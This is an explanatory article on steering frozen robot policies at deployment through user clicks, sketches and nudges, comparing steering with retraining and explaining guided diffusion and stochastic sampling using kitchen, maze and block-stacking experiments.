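# Steering robot policies at test time through end-user feedback: what it asks of users and what it assumes

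## What counts as steering a robot policy at test time

Steering a robot policy means changing what a trained robot does while it runs, without changing what it has learned. The policy is the learned function that chooses the robot's next actions from what it senses. To steer it, the user clicks on an object in a camera image, draws a path, pushes the arm aside or says a few words, and software uses that input to change the robot's motion. Researchers use "test time", "inference time" and "deployment" interchangeably for the period when the robot is in use.

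### How a robot acquires a policy

Most policies in this field come from imitation learning. A person performs a task many times through the robot, either driving it remotely or moving its arm by hand, while the robot records its camera images and movements. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest form of learning from such demonstrations as regression, in which training fits a function that maps observations to actions. Larger recent policies, known as vision-language-action models, also take a written instruction and learn from demonstrations of many tasks.

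Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, built a toy kitchen and guided a robot arm by hand through two tasks, putting a bowl in the microwave and putting a bowl in the sink. They recorded each task 60 times and trained a single policy on the combined recordings, which can do either task. Suppose the arm sets off for the microwave and the user wants the bowl in the sink. The robot has the skill the user wants but has begun the other valid task. Wang (2025), in *Steering Robots with Inference-Time Interactions*, an MIT doctoral thesis, proposes viewing policy errors this way, as "task misspecifications rather than skill deficiencies".

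Many failures do not fit that description. A common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those it meets in use. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that was trained at the factory on ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The paper distinguishes changes in the scene from changes in the objective. The objective changes if, for example, training rewarded fetching apples but the owner would be happy with any fruit. A robot's own small errors can also lead it into unfamiliar situations, since each may leave the arm somewhere no demonstration passed through. Wang and colleagues warn that naive intervention by a user can make the shift worse.

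The classic remedy for drift is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) tested on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for the situations the learner reached, and training continues with those examples added. In HG-DAgger, a later, human-gated version, a person watches the robot and takes control when it goes wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses HG-DAgger as a baseline, training the policy on the recorded takeovers and the original demonstrations. Both methods use the corrections to update the policy's parameters, the numbers learned during training.

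### Why one situation can yield several motions

In one test from Chi and colleagues, a robot has to push a T-shaped block to a target and can go around the block on the left or the right. Both routes work, but their average may lead straight into the block. A generative policy avoids this problem by learning a range of motions and sampling one, so it can move differently on different tries in the same situation.

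Diffusion and flow-matching policies are the generative policies that matter most for steering, and both produce a motion by denoising. They start with random numbers arranged in the same format as a motion. A neural network takes these numbers and the camera images and estimates how the numbers should change to look more like a demonstrated motion. The program moves them a little in that direction and repeats the process. After a fixed number of rounds, the numbers describe a motion the arm can carry out. Chi and colleagues used ten rounds on their real robots, taking about a tenth of a second in total on a consumer graphics card.

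The motion a policy produces depends heavily on the starting noise. Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlowDAgger* that if the denoising steps add no further randomness, the starting noise alone determines the motion for a given observation. In the kitchen, one draw of noise may lead to a reach for the microwave and another to a reach for the sink. These motions need not be equally likely. In *RoboPrompt*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained three policies to put bread in a pot, a left toaster slot or a right one, with 46 demonstrations for each destination. Each policy still favored some destinations over others, and the pattern differed between policies.

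These policies plan a short run of actions, called an action chunk, carry out some or all of it, and then observe the scene again. Chunks keep the arm from switching back and forth between a left route and a right one, but make the robot somewhat less responsive. A conventional diffusion or flow-matching policy must also finish denoising before the robot can move, as *Streaming Flow Policy* (2025) notes. A user's click that acts through the denoising process therefore affects the next chunk, not the one already being carried out.

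### Three questions that define steering

Three things distinguish steering from related methods: which parameters change, who gives the input (and how much of the motion it determines), and how soon the input takes effect.

The base policy is the policy as delivered. Steering keeps it frozen, so none of its parameters change. The input determines part of the motion, and the policy determines the rest. The input takes effect within the run, usually at the next chunk. Steering is called user steering when the input comes from an end user, the person the robot serves, who may know nothing about robotics. In the kitchen, the user clicks on the sink and the arm changes course, but the policy still does the carrying and placing. Because the click doesn't change the policy, the arm may well head for the microwave again the next morning.

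Some authors define steering more narrowly. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, write that steering "only selects or reshapes what the policy would produce", and distinguish their own method from steering because it can push a motion outside that range. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) derives the same limit for a method that adds offsets during denoising, in which a chunk with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability. Zou and colleagues use "steering" for a system in which a separate model drafts the motion before the base policy refines it, so that the robot can leave the policy's usual range. *RL²-VLA* (2026) calls both kinds of method inference-time steering. The wider usage is more practical because anyone with access to a system can check whether its parameters changed, whereas the full range of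 motions a large policy might produce is very hard to establish.

**Retraining** differs from steering in whether the policy's parameters change and when the feedback takes effect, though the user's gesture may be identical. In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), users take over the robot or nudge it during a session, as they might when steering, but the system then updates the policy from this input, and the change persists into later sessions. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, defines its field by the requirement that the robot's performance on a task improve over time because of the interaction. Steering a frozen policy does not meet this requirement because it is designed to leave the policy unchanged.

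**Full teleoperation** changes no parameters and takes effect immediately, but the person, not the policy, supplies the entire motion. A takeover is temporary teleoperation during an otherwise autonomous run. In practice, teleoperation requires the person to specify more than steering does. A remote operator has to give the gripper's position and orientation from moment to moment, while someone steering the policy can click on the sink to give a single location.

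**Shared control** is harder to separate from steering because it mixes the person's commands with the policy's. *Who Taught the Robot That?* measures the mixture by correction strength. At 0.3, the executed action is 70% the robot's own, and at 1 the person has taken over completely. When the policy is frozen, shared control matches steering on parameters and timing, and *SAPS* (2026), which blends teleoperation commands with a pretrained policy's actions, presents the result as steering. The two differ by degree in how much input they need. Blending requires someone at the controls sending low-level commands, whereas steering can work from an occasional hint.

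**A new instruction** also comes from the user and leaves the parameters alone, but it uses an input that the policy had from the start. It works only if training tied the words to the right motions, which it often did not. In the bread experiment, all the demonstrations carried the same text whichever slot the bread went to, so the policy could not learn from them to connect a sentence with a particular slot. Kwon and colleagues saw policies respond to "the middle bowl" by taking the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one in the row on the table. Giving an instruction before the robot starts is ordinary use, but rewording it mid-run in response to what the arm is doing can reasonably be called steering through language.

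### Cases at the boundary

Some methods keep the base policy frozen and train a small added model from human corrections. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) trains such a model to adjust the base policy's actions, and Murray and colleagues train one to choose the starting noise. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), Singh, Caniot and colleagues use corrections to decide when an added model should act and in which directions it may move the arm, and the model learns the rest by trial and error. In all three, the base policy passes the parameter test and the added model does steer it. From the user's side, though, this is retraining with fewer parameters, because a correction changes the robot's behaviour only after a round of training. Singh and colleagues state explicitly that no human is present at deployment.

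The one-sentence method of Kwon and colleagues looks similar, but it counts as user steering because no model learns from the sentence. A person watches a failed run and writes something like "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a brief push on the robot's actions, and the system replays that push on later runs, so the correction first takes effect one run after the failure.

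A steered run can also become training data. Zou and colleagues keep the steered runs that most resemble expert demonstrations and retrain the policy on an equal mix of those runs and the original data. Steering happens while the user draws on the camera image, and the later training job is retraining because it produces a new base policy. They report an average gain of 15.5% for one policy after two or three rounds, which is evidence for retraining on steered runs rather than for what a user can achieve by steering alone.

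The remaining case is steering without user feedback. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026), a frozen policy samples several action chunks, and a verifier, a model that judges candidate motions, picks one to execute by comparing each with a path that a vision-language model drew at the start of the task. This is steering because the parameters stay fixed and the choice takes effect immediately, but the user contributes only the original instruction. *RoboIRS* (2026) also steers without user feedback, by shifting a frozen policy's internal activations using vectors computed from past successes and failures. Selecting among sampled motions would need only a different scoring method to involve the user. One of the methods that Wang and colleagues compare also executes the best of a batch of sampled motions, but scores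 them using the user's own point or sketch. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) falls between these cases, with a verifier that chooses a motion when its uncertainty is low and can otherwise ask for clarification or call for retraining.

### From test-time feedback to frozen policies

The idea took its present form over about three years. In 2023 Peng and colleagues argued that end users are uniquely placed to say which features of a scene matter to their task, and described their goal as "interactive alignment of robotic policies at test-time". Their method collects a demonstration and some answers from the user and then fine-tunes the policy, so it counts as retraining if the test is whether the policy's parameters change. Its contribution was to have the end user supply the correction, which at the time usually came from an engineer or a trained demonstrator.

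Like Peng's group, Wang and colleagues involved the user, but they did not fine-tune the policy. The two papers share an author, the MIT roboticist Julie Shah. The 2024 work by Wang and colleagues mainly used diffusion policies, which Chi and colleagues had introduced in early 2023. A frozen diffusion policy can generate several motions to choose from, and it generates each one in steps, which allows intervention along the way. Wang's thesis described pretrained policies as "a fixed skill repertoire" that users direct.

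In 2026 researchers began using the word well beyond that setting. They applied steering to large vision-language-action models, and much of the new work replaced the user's input with a verifier, a learned noise model or statistics from earlier runs. In October, Zou and colleagues returned to user input, in the form of sketched traces, target points and coarse directions, and tested it on three different policies. They also trained on the steered runs, a partial return to the fine-tuning that Peng's group started from.

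## The argument for user steering instead of retraining

When a robot does the wrong thing, engineers usually fine-tune its policy, which means training it further on recorded demonstrations of the right thing. The argument for steering starts from the fact that most owners are not engineers. In *Robotic helper making mistakes?*, an MIT EECS news article about the toy-kitchen experiments, Wang said that "we can't expect laypeople to perform data collection" or to fine-tune a neural network. Wang added that consumers will expect the robot to work out of the box and, if it doesn't, will want "an intuitive mechanism to customize it".

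Wang's 2025 thesis makes the case at greatest length, using the example of a grocery store that buys a robot to stack shelves. The store fine-tunes the policy on data collected on site, which improves the robot's performance, but the robot eventually fails when it meets a situation or command that the fine-tuning did not cover. The store could stop the robot and fine-tune again, but Wang argues that users expect a fix within "seconds, not hours" and that repeated stoppages would erode their trust. Wang instead proposes that staff steer the robot past the problem while the system logs their corrections, and that any further fine-tuning wait until the robot is off duty.

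The argument has five premises:

1. A policy trained elsewhere will sometimes act against its user's wishes.
2. Lay users cannot collect data and retrain a model.
3. The wanted behaviour is often already among those the policy can produce.
4. A simple input is enough to select it.
5. Giving that input costs the user less than the alternatives.

If all five premises hold, a user whose robot has gone wrong should steer it and leave retraining for later. Premise 3 limits how many failures the argument covers. The thesis names two main sources of policy errors, a missing skill and a misspecified task, and accepts that a missing skill may require fine-tuning. Two months earlier, the abstract in the notice of Wang's thesis defence, MIT CSAIL's *Steering Robots with Inference-Time Interactions* (2025), had framed policy errors in general as misspecifications. The thesis's narrower version is easier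 to defend, but it leaves a good deal of room for retraining, since the grocery store fine-tunes once before the robot starts work and may do so again later.

### How often policies go against their users

Even strong policies fail fairly often on unfamiliar tasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence and reports success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks from the training data but fall to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. These rates don't distinguish a robot that drops the right bowl from one that successfully puts away the wrong bowl. Only the second failure is relevant to steering, because the robot did something other than what the user wanted.

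Wang's kitchen experiment separates the two. Without steering, the robot successfully did something other than what the user wanted in 56% of trials, while its motion failed in only 10%. The 56% doesn't predict how often this would happen in a home, though, because the experiment asked users to choose a different skill from the one the robot had just sampled.

Ai and colleagues provide better evidence by testing instructions that contradict patterns in the training data. In that data, robots clearing a table always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, two earlier models from the same company struggled, and π0.7 did much better. In a similar test, the data contained food moving from the fridge to the microwave but never back, and π0.7 managed the return trip reliably only when a second model supplied pictures of the intended result.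 These robots had the physical skills and a clear instruction, but their training still biased them towards the usual task.

Premise 1 therefore holds as long as it includes the word "sometimes". Wang expects the problem to last, because no training set can cover the variety of places and tasks that robots will encounter. Wang adds in the thesis that policies are unlikely to reach 99.99% reliability without data from real use, so people would have to accept robots into homes and shops before they are fully reliable. This is a forecast, and the progress from the earlier models to π0.7 suggests that robots will ignore a smaller share of instructions. Some mismatches would remain even if the forecast is wrong, because even a flawless policy has no way to work out which shelf a particular household uses for its bowls.

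### What retraining costs

The kitchen policy learned from 60 demonstrations per destination and the bread policy from 46, and training the kitchen policy took 40,000 steps. By these figures, teaching a small policy one new destination takes about fifty careful demonstrations, followed by a training job that someone has to set up and check.

Robots can collect some data by themselves if they can reset the task and software can label the results. In another experiment from the thesis, a robot arm traced paths across coloured regions of a tabletop and gathered 2,000 labelled runs in two hours without supervision. The arm could return itself to a starting position, and software labelled each run as a success or failure. For a second task, scooping marbles, Wang had no easy way to reset the scene, so people demonstrated both the successes and the failures by hand. Both datasets trained a model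 that recognises the stage of a task, but a policy that learns from its own attempts also needs the scene reset between them. Most housework, like scooping marbles, is hard to reset.

Demonstrating also takes skill. Ai and colleagues asked ten teleoperators to fold a shirt with a large two-armed robot on which they had never tried the task. The operators averaged 375 hours of practice and all ranked in the top 2% by experience, but they still failed about one attempt in five. Amateur demonstrations may also make a model worse. In the same paper, the researchers trained versions of the model on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of their laundry-folding data. Without labels for speed and quality, the model could get worse as they added weaker demonstrations. With the labels it kept improving, but people had to grade the data first.

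Equipment and labelling add to the cost of retraining. Ai and colleagues say demonstrations are substantially more expensive and difficult to collect on heavy industrial arms than on light, low-cost ones. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, call human labelling of large robot datasets expensive and labour-intensive. Wang points out that users often lack the infrastructure to collect data and train models, and that fine-tuning during working hours would disrupt the work even for those who have it.

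This supports premise 2 for a user working alone. But the premise covers both collecting data and training on it, and users may be able to collect the data. Ai and colleagues talked π0.7 through unfamiliar kitchen tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, with instructions like "open the air fryer". They then trained a second policy on these sessions to issue the instructions itself. Across five tasks, the resulting autonomous system performed about as well as π0.7 had under live coaching, with no new teleoperation. An owner could plausibly coach a robot this way and leave the training to the manufacturer, and premise 2 is much weaker when applied to that arrangement.

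### Where the argument is still open

The argument depends mainly on premises 3 to 5, which the first two do not support. Premise 3 was guaranteed in the kitchen experiment because the training data covered every task a user could ask for. Clicking on the camera image raised aligned success, the share of trials in which the robot did what the user asked and succeeded, from 34% to 55%. The news article reports this gain as 21 percent, but it is 21 percentage points. This simple input helped considerably, but the robot still fell short in nearly half the trials, even under conditions that favoured steering.

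To test premise 3 properly, researchers would need to run policies in homes they were not trained for and count how often the policy can produce the motion the user wants. To test premise 4, they would need trials in which users give a click or a short phrase, and they would need to measure aligned success, because a robot that turns towards the right bowl and then drops it has not helped its user.

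Premise 5 concerns people's time and attention. Zou and colleagues gave six first-time users a five-minute introduction, then had each try the bread task five times. They made about as much progress as experienced users but intervened more often, because the experienced users could anticipate and prevent failures. This suggests that people can start quickly, but five trials are too few to tell how much time and attention steering takes from someone who does it every day.

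### Retraining by the manufacturer

The manufacturer could do the retraining and send every owner the improved policy. It can hire skilled operators and pool failures from many robots, and it pays for the training only once. π0.7 shows that this can work well. Its training data included failed runs, human interventions and runs by earlier models, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. The general model performed about as well as specialist models that the company had tuned separately for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It completed more successful runs per hour than the specialists did when folding varied laundry and building boxes.

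Retraining of this kind is plainly the better remedy when a robot lacks a skill, because it can teach the robot skills that no click could elicit from the old policy. It also requires nothing from the owner, and the improvement holds when nobody is watching the robot.

Owners still have to wait for the update, and they don't all want the same thing. If two households keep their bowls in different places, more training can enable the robot to serve both, but somebody in each house must still tell it where the bowls go. The manufacturer also depends on hearing about failures, and logged corrections can help with this. When Zou and colleagues retrained their three policies on steered runs, users steered less over successive rounds, so steering and retraining can each reduce the effort the other requires.

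### Policies trained to take richer prompts

Another approach accepts that users will need to direct the robot and trains the policy to follow their directions. In π0.7, each training example has a prompt that can contain the overall task, the current step, a speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. Some examples also include pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The researchers randomly leave out parts of the prompt during training so that the policy can work with whichever parts it receives later. When they run the robot, they request the top quality score, no mistakes and a fast run, and a separate image model generates the pictures.

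This made π0.7 much better at following instructions than its predecessors. Ai and colleagues tested it on sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They also tried indirect requests, such as asking for the object one would use to eat soup. π0.7 clearly outperformed the older models on both kinds of instruction.

Chen and colleagues focus on the kinds of command a policy can accept. They started from an existing dataset with about 38,000 task labels. They used vision and language models to locate the objects, trace the gripper's path and divide each recording into steps, then used a model to generate nearly two million commands from this information. Some commands name a step ("reach for the carrot") or a bare movement ("move left"), while others give the pixel position of an object or a path for the gripper. During training,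 they replaced the original label for each moment of a recording with a randomly chosen command. The policy can therefore grasp an object at a given position in the image even if its training never included the object's name.

That is nearly the same input as the click in Wang's kitchen. Wang's software pushes the motions of an already trained policy towards the clicked point, whereas Chen's group trained the policy on the link between points and motions. Wang acknowledges the advantage of doing this in training, writing in the thesis that making a policy steerable afterwards "inevitably introduces some distribution shift", and looks forward to policies that take user interactions as an ordinary input. Training those would require large datasets of people interacting with robots, which Wang hopes to get by first deploying robots that users can steer.

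So promptable policies are an alternative to particular steering methods more than to user steering itself, because a person who gives π0.7 a new instruction partway through a run is also steering a frozen policy. That person still has to notice the problem and find words that work. For the air fryer, asking for the whole task at once would not have worked, and the coach had to guide the robot through a procedure that could last up to five minutes. The researchers chose the settings for speed and quality. In the main experiments with Chen's system, vision-language models chose the commands, issuing a new one every few steps, so the results don't show how well a person would do with the same interface.

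A third design builds steering into the policy itself. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy whose two layers are a map of the task's stages and a controller that produces the movements. The user states a preference, such as picking up the red cube first, and a vision-language model translates it into formal rules about which sequences of stages are acceptable. The software then removes every route through the map that breaks the rules, along with the recorded motions for those routes. The controller is not retrained. The robot followed preferences in 70.9% of simulated trials and 92.5% of real ones, ahead of a prompted π0.5. But π0.5 is one of the older models that π0.7 outperformed at following instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that this design beats the best promptable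 policies. The design also works only if the developer has built the policy in two layers from the start.

### Speed, overall cost and control

Supporters of steering tend to switch between claiming that it is faster than retraining, that it is cheaper, and that it gives the user control. A method could have any one of these advantages without the others.

Speed is the easiest part of the argument to support. Most of the robots running π0.7 carry out 50 actions per second and execute 15 or 25 of them before taking up a new chunk, so a new command can affect the motion within about half a second, plus computing time, which is far faster than any training job. The wait for the next chunk can still be too long when the scene is changing. In a difficult simulated block-pushing test in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), conventional chunk-based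 policies with guidance succeeded in 12% and 8% of trials, while versions that generate each action as they go reached 30% to 36%. The guidance came from formulas for goals such as avoiding obstacles, so these figures reflect the machine's delay but not a user's reaction time. The speed of user steering should be measured from when the user notices a mistake to when the robot does the right thing, including any failed corrections.

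Whether steering takes less time than retraining depends on how often the same mistake recurs. Suppose retraining takes *R* hours of someone's time, each correction takes *c* hours, and retraining would prevent *k* corrections a week. Retraining then saves as much time as it took after *R*/(*ck*) weeks. With invented numbers, if retraining takes two hours and prevents twenty ten-second corrections a week, that point comes after 36 weeks. It comes far sooner for a manufacturer whose retraining serves thousands of owners. The formula omits the time people spend watching for mistakes, which may well exceed the time they spend correcting them. Retraining saves that time only if it makes the robot reliable enough to leave alone.

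Steering also takes work to set up. The second half of Wang's thesis develops a method that can guarantee success even when users push the arm around, provided that the software is given the stages of the task and can detect each change of stage. Specifying the stages takes expert knowledge, and learning to detect them takes many trial runs, including the 2,000 on the tabletop. To show that steering takes less work overall, a study would have to follow the same households for months and count everyone's hours, including the developer's.

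The argument about control is partly moral. People have a strong claim to decide how a robot handles their belongings or feeds them, even when correcting it is slow or tiring. Steering that is fast and takes little compute doesn't always give them that control. Zhang and Shah's verifier scores five candidate motions in under a millisecond without involving anyone, which may make the robot more reliable but gives its user no further say.

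The other part of the argument is empirical, because a right to decide is worth little if the robot doesn't respond. In the kitchen, the robot attempted what the user wanted in 71% of trials when the user clicked, compared with 38% without steering. Moving the arm by hand raised the figure to 89%, but the motion was then valid and successful in only 37% of trials. Wang describes the click-based method as giving the robot an idea of what the user intends "rather than just imposing the user's will". This restraint keeps the robot from knocking things over, but it also means that the policy's usual motions can override the user's choice. A direct test of control would have users request safe motions that the policy rarely produces by itself and count how often the robot performs them.

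## How user input changes the robot's motion

A click on the sink gives the robot a row and a column in a camera image, but a motion is a long list of gripper positions. Inference-Time Policy Steering, a framework Wang and colleagues published at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025, connects them in two stages. An objective function scores how poorly a candidate motion fits the user's input, and a sampling method uses that score to change which motion the frozen policy produces. In the toy kitchen, clicks led to aligned success in 32% of trials with one sampling method and 55% with another.

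### Scoring a motion against the input

Wang and colleagues write a motion as τ, a list of *T* gripper positions, where *s*ₜ is the position at step *t*. The user's input is *z*, and the objective ξ is lower when the motion fits that input better.

When the user clicks on a pixel, a depth camera supplies the distance to whatever is there, which turns the pixel into a point *z* in the room. The objective is the average distance between that point and every position in the motion:

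ξ(τ, *z*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*s*ₜ − *z*‖

Because the average covers the whole motion, going straight to the point and staying there scores better than arriving at the last moment. The formula doesn't specify what the gripper should do at the point, such as grasp a bowl or open a door, so the policy has to supply that.

A sketch is a path with its own position *z*ₜ for each step, and the objective adds up the distances step by step:

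ξ(τ, *z*) = Σₜ ‖*s*ₜ − *z*ₜ‖

If the sketch has a different number of points from the motion, the software resamples the sketch evenly to match. The score therefore depends on timing as well as shape, so a motion that follows the drawn line but starts slowly scores worse. The sketch formula uses a sum and the click formula uses an average, so the same guidance setting pulls each position harder with a sketch than with a click.

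For a nudge, the user pushes the arm through the first *k* positions, and the objective allows no compromise:

ξ(τ, *z*) = 0 if *s*ₜ = *z*ₜ for every *t* ≤ *k*, and ∞ otherwise

A score that is either zero or infinite doesn't indicate how to improve a motion that fails to meet the condition, so the software meets it directly by replacing the first *k* positions with the ones the user chose. The policy then plans the rest of the motion from where the arm has ended up.

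### Six sampling methods

Wang and colleagues compare six ways of producing a motion. **Random sampling** is the unsteered baseline, in which the policy produces a motion and the software ignores the user's input.

**Output perturbation** applies when the user nudges the robot. The user's movement overrides the start of the policy's motion, and the policy samples a continuation from the new position. The motion starts exactly as the user wants, but the policy may have no valid way to continue from there. If nobody can touch the robot, the first part of a sketch can replace the nudge.

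In **post-hoc ranking**, the policy generates a batch of motions and the robot executes the one with the lowest ξ. Steering doesn't distort the motions, because each one comes directly from the policy. But the batch may not contain the motion the user wants. If only 1% of the policy's samples head for the sink, about 72% of batches of 32 will contain no such motion (0.99³²).

These methods work with any generative policy, while the other three use denoising. **Biased initialization** starts the denoising from the user's click or sketch with random noise added, instead of from pure noise. The process therefore begins near the motion the user wants, but the input has no further influence, so the motion can drift away from it.

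**Guided diffusion** applies the input at every denoising step. The steps count down from *i* = *N* (pure noise) to 0 (a finished motion), and ε is the policy network's estimate of the noise in the current draft τᵢ. Guided diffusion adds to that estimate the gradient ∇ξ, the direction in which the draft's fit to the input gets worse fastest, so that each step moves the draft away from both:

τᵢ₋₁ = αᵢ(τᵢ − γᵢ[ε(τᵢ, *i*) + βᵢ∇ξ(τᵢ, *z*)]) + σᵢη

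Here η is fresh random noise, and αᵢ, γᵢ and σᵢ are fixed numbers that control the size of each step. The guide ratio βᵢ sets the weight of the user's input. When βᵢ is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary policy.

**Stochastic sampling** uses the same two ingredients but stays at each noise level for several steps. It applies the update

τᵢ ← τᵢ − γᵢ[ε(τᵢ, *i*) + βᵢ∇ξ(τᵢ, *z*)] + σᵢη

At each noise level *i*, the program predicts a clean motion from the draft and adds noise back up to level *i*. It does this *M* − 1 times, then takes one guided-diffusion step down to the next level. This changes only four lines of a guided-diffusion program. The method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of techniques that sample from a distribution by taking many small random steps until the samples follow that distribution.

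### Why repetition helps: sums and products

According to Wang and colleagues, guided diffusion draws approximately from a weighted sum of two distributions, the policy's motions and the user's preference, whereas stochastic sampling draws approximately from their product. A motion is likely under the sum if it is likely under either distribution, but likely under the product only if both give it a reasonable probability.

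A constructed example shows the difference. Suppose a single number describes each motion, and the policy's motions fall equally into two clusters, at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The user points at 0.4, where no demonstration lies. Let the preference fall off with squared distance from 0.4, as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. (The real objectives use plain distance, but squared distance makes the arithmetic exact.)

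Multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve, centred between them and closer to the narrower one. The cluster at +1 moves to

(1/0.1² × 1 + 1/0.5² × 0.4) / (1/0.1² + 1/0.5²) = 101.6/104 ≈ 0.98

and the cluster at −1 moves to about −0.95. Their relative weights depend on their distances from 0.4:

exp(−0.6²/0.52) : exp(−1.4²/0.52) ≈ 0.500 : 0.023

The product therefore puts about 96% of its weight near 0.98, so the robot makes an ordinary motion from the cluster nearer to the user's point. An equal-weight sum spreads half of its weight around 0.4, which leaves about 16% of the total between 0.2 and 0.6, compared with less than 0.01% for the product. If −1 is the microwave and +1 is the sink, a sample from that middle range sends the gripper somewhere between them.

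Adding gradients normally corresponds to multiplying distributions, but guided diffusion doesn't sample from the product of the policy's distribution and the user's preference. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on combining diffusion models whose lead author also worked on the steering framework, explains why. Denoising passes through a series of blurred versions of its target, so to reach the product, each stage should use a blurred version of the product. Guided diffusion instead blurs the policy's distribution and then combines it with the preference, which gives a different result at every stage except the last.

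In the constructed example, when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the properly blurred product centres on 0.89 because nearly all of its weight comes from the cluster at +1. Blurring the policy first merges its two clusters into one broad hump around zero, and combining that hump with the preference gives a centre of 0.38. A draft that takes one step per stage therefore moves toward the wrong place for much of the process and has little time to recover as the noise shrinks. Repeating the step lets the draft settle at each stage, and at the final stage the combined distribution is the true product. With only a few repetitions, the result is still approximate.

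Du and colleagues also show that adding gradients cannot produce a true mixture of two distributions, so "sum" only roughly describes where guided samples land and is not an exact account of what the formula computes.

A product does not guarantee a valid motion either. If the user's influence in the example is 25 times stronger, the preference becomes as narrow as the policy's clusters, and the product moves to 0.70, three standard deviations from the nearest demonstrated behaviour. Stochastic sampling tolerates stronger influence than guided diffusion does, but strong enough influence will still produce a motion unlike anything the policy learned.

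### The maze: following a sketch without hitting walls

Wang and colleagues first tested the methods in a simulated maze. They trained policies on 4 million steps of collision-free wandering between random locations. They chose 100 locations and paired each with a sketch, which could pass through walls. For each sketch, the policy generated 32 motions. The researchers measured the distance from the sketch to the closest motion and to the average motion, and counted collisions.

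| Method with the diffusion policy | Distance, closest motion | Distance, average motion | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Output perturbation | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2% |
| Post-hoc ranking | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Biased initialization | 0.11 | 0.14 | 6% |
| Guided diffusion | 0.11 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Stochastic sampling | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1% |

Ranking found a motion closer to the sketch without adding collisions, but it left the batch average unchanged because it only selects from motions the policy already produces. Biased initialization and guided diffusion moved the whole batch towards the sketch but caused six times as many collisions. Stochastic sampling followed the sketch most closely and collided no more often than the unsteered policy, as expected from the product account.

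The researchers repeated the test with an action chunking transformer, a policy that produced nearly the same motion each time in this maze. Ranking had no distinct motions to choose between, so the distance stayed at 0.26. Output perturbation didn't reduce the distance either, and it raised collisions from 16% to 35%. Steering by selection thus depends on the policy producing several different motions, and steering by force depends on the policy still working from unfamiliar positions.

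### Block stacking: when to stop guiding

In the block-stacking experiment, also in simulation, the user's input guided the robot's choice of task instead of the shape of its path. A motion planner generated 5 million training steps in which a robot picked up and placed four blocks in random order, sometimes taking apart a half-built tower. The resulting policy could handle any block but had no preferred order. A user in virtual reality watched the policy's unsteered motions, then drew a 3D path to indicate the next block in a particular tower.

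| Method | Intended task, success | Intended task, failure | Other task, success | Other task, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks: post-hoc ranking | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Blocks: guidance throughout | 15% | 71% | 0% | 14% |
| Blocks: guidance for the first half | 67% | 16% | 17% | 0% |
| Kitchen: random sampling | 34% | 4% | 56% | 6% |
| Kitchen: guided diffusion | 32% | 5% | 50% | 13% |
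| Kitchen: stochastic sampling | 55% | 16% | 18% | 11% |
| Kitchen: physical correction | 30% | 59% | 7% | 4% |

Ranking never caused a failed grasp or placement, but the robot went for the intended block in only a third of trials. With guidance at all 100 denoising steps, the robot went for the intended block in 86% of trials but usually failed to grasp or place it. It succeeded with the intended block in 15% of trials, less than half the rate with ranking.

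Wang and colleagues then set the guide ratio to zero for the last 50 denoising steps. Task alignment hardly changed, at 83%, while aligned success rose to 67%. Early steps set the overall path of a motion, and later steps fill in the detail. Under full guidance, the arm copied the curve of the user's hand-drawn sketch. With guidance for only the first half of the steps, it moved straight to the same block, as in the planner's demonstrations. The user had drawn the curve only to pick out a block, so the arm did not need to copy it.

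This result suggests that much of the damage from guidance is avoidable when the user is choosing between tasks. The result would be less useful to someone who cares about the path, such as a user who wants to keep the arm away from a vase. The paper gives the guide ratio as 25 in its text and 100 in its results, so the strength of the full guidance is uncertain. It also reports no stochastic sampling for this task, so it is unclear whether repeating the steps works better than stopping early.

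### The kitchen: clicks and pushes on a real robot

In the kitchen experiment, Wang and colleagues ran the policy on a real arm at 7 updates per second. A user watched the arm begin a randomly sampled skill, then chose a different one by clicking on the camera image or moving the gripper by hand. A red sphere marked the clicked location and turned green when steering began. To succeed, the robot had to perform skills in a valid order as well as grasp objects properly, since it cannot put a bowl in the microwave before opening the door.

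Guided diffusion did not improve task alignment, producing the intended skill in 37% of trials compared with 38% without steering. Its guide ratio was limited to 5 because higher values made the motion incoherent without improving alignment. With stochastic sampling, the motion stayed coherent at a guide ratio of 100, and task alignment rose to 71%.

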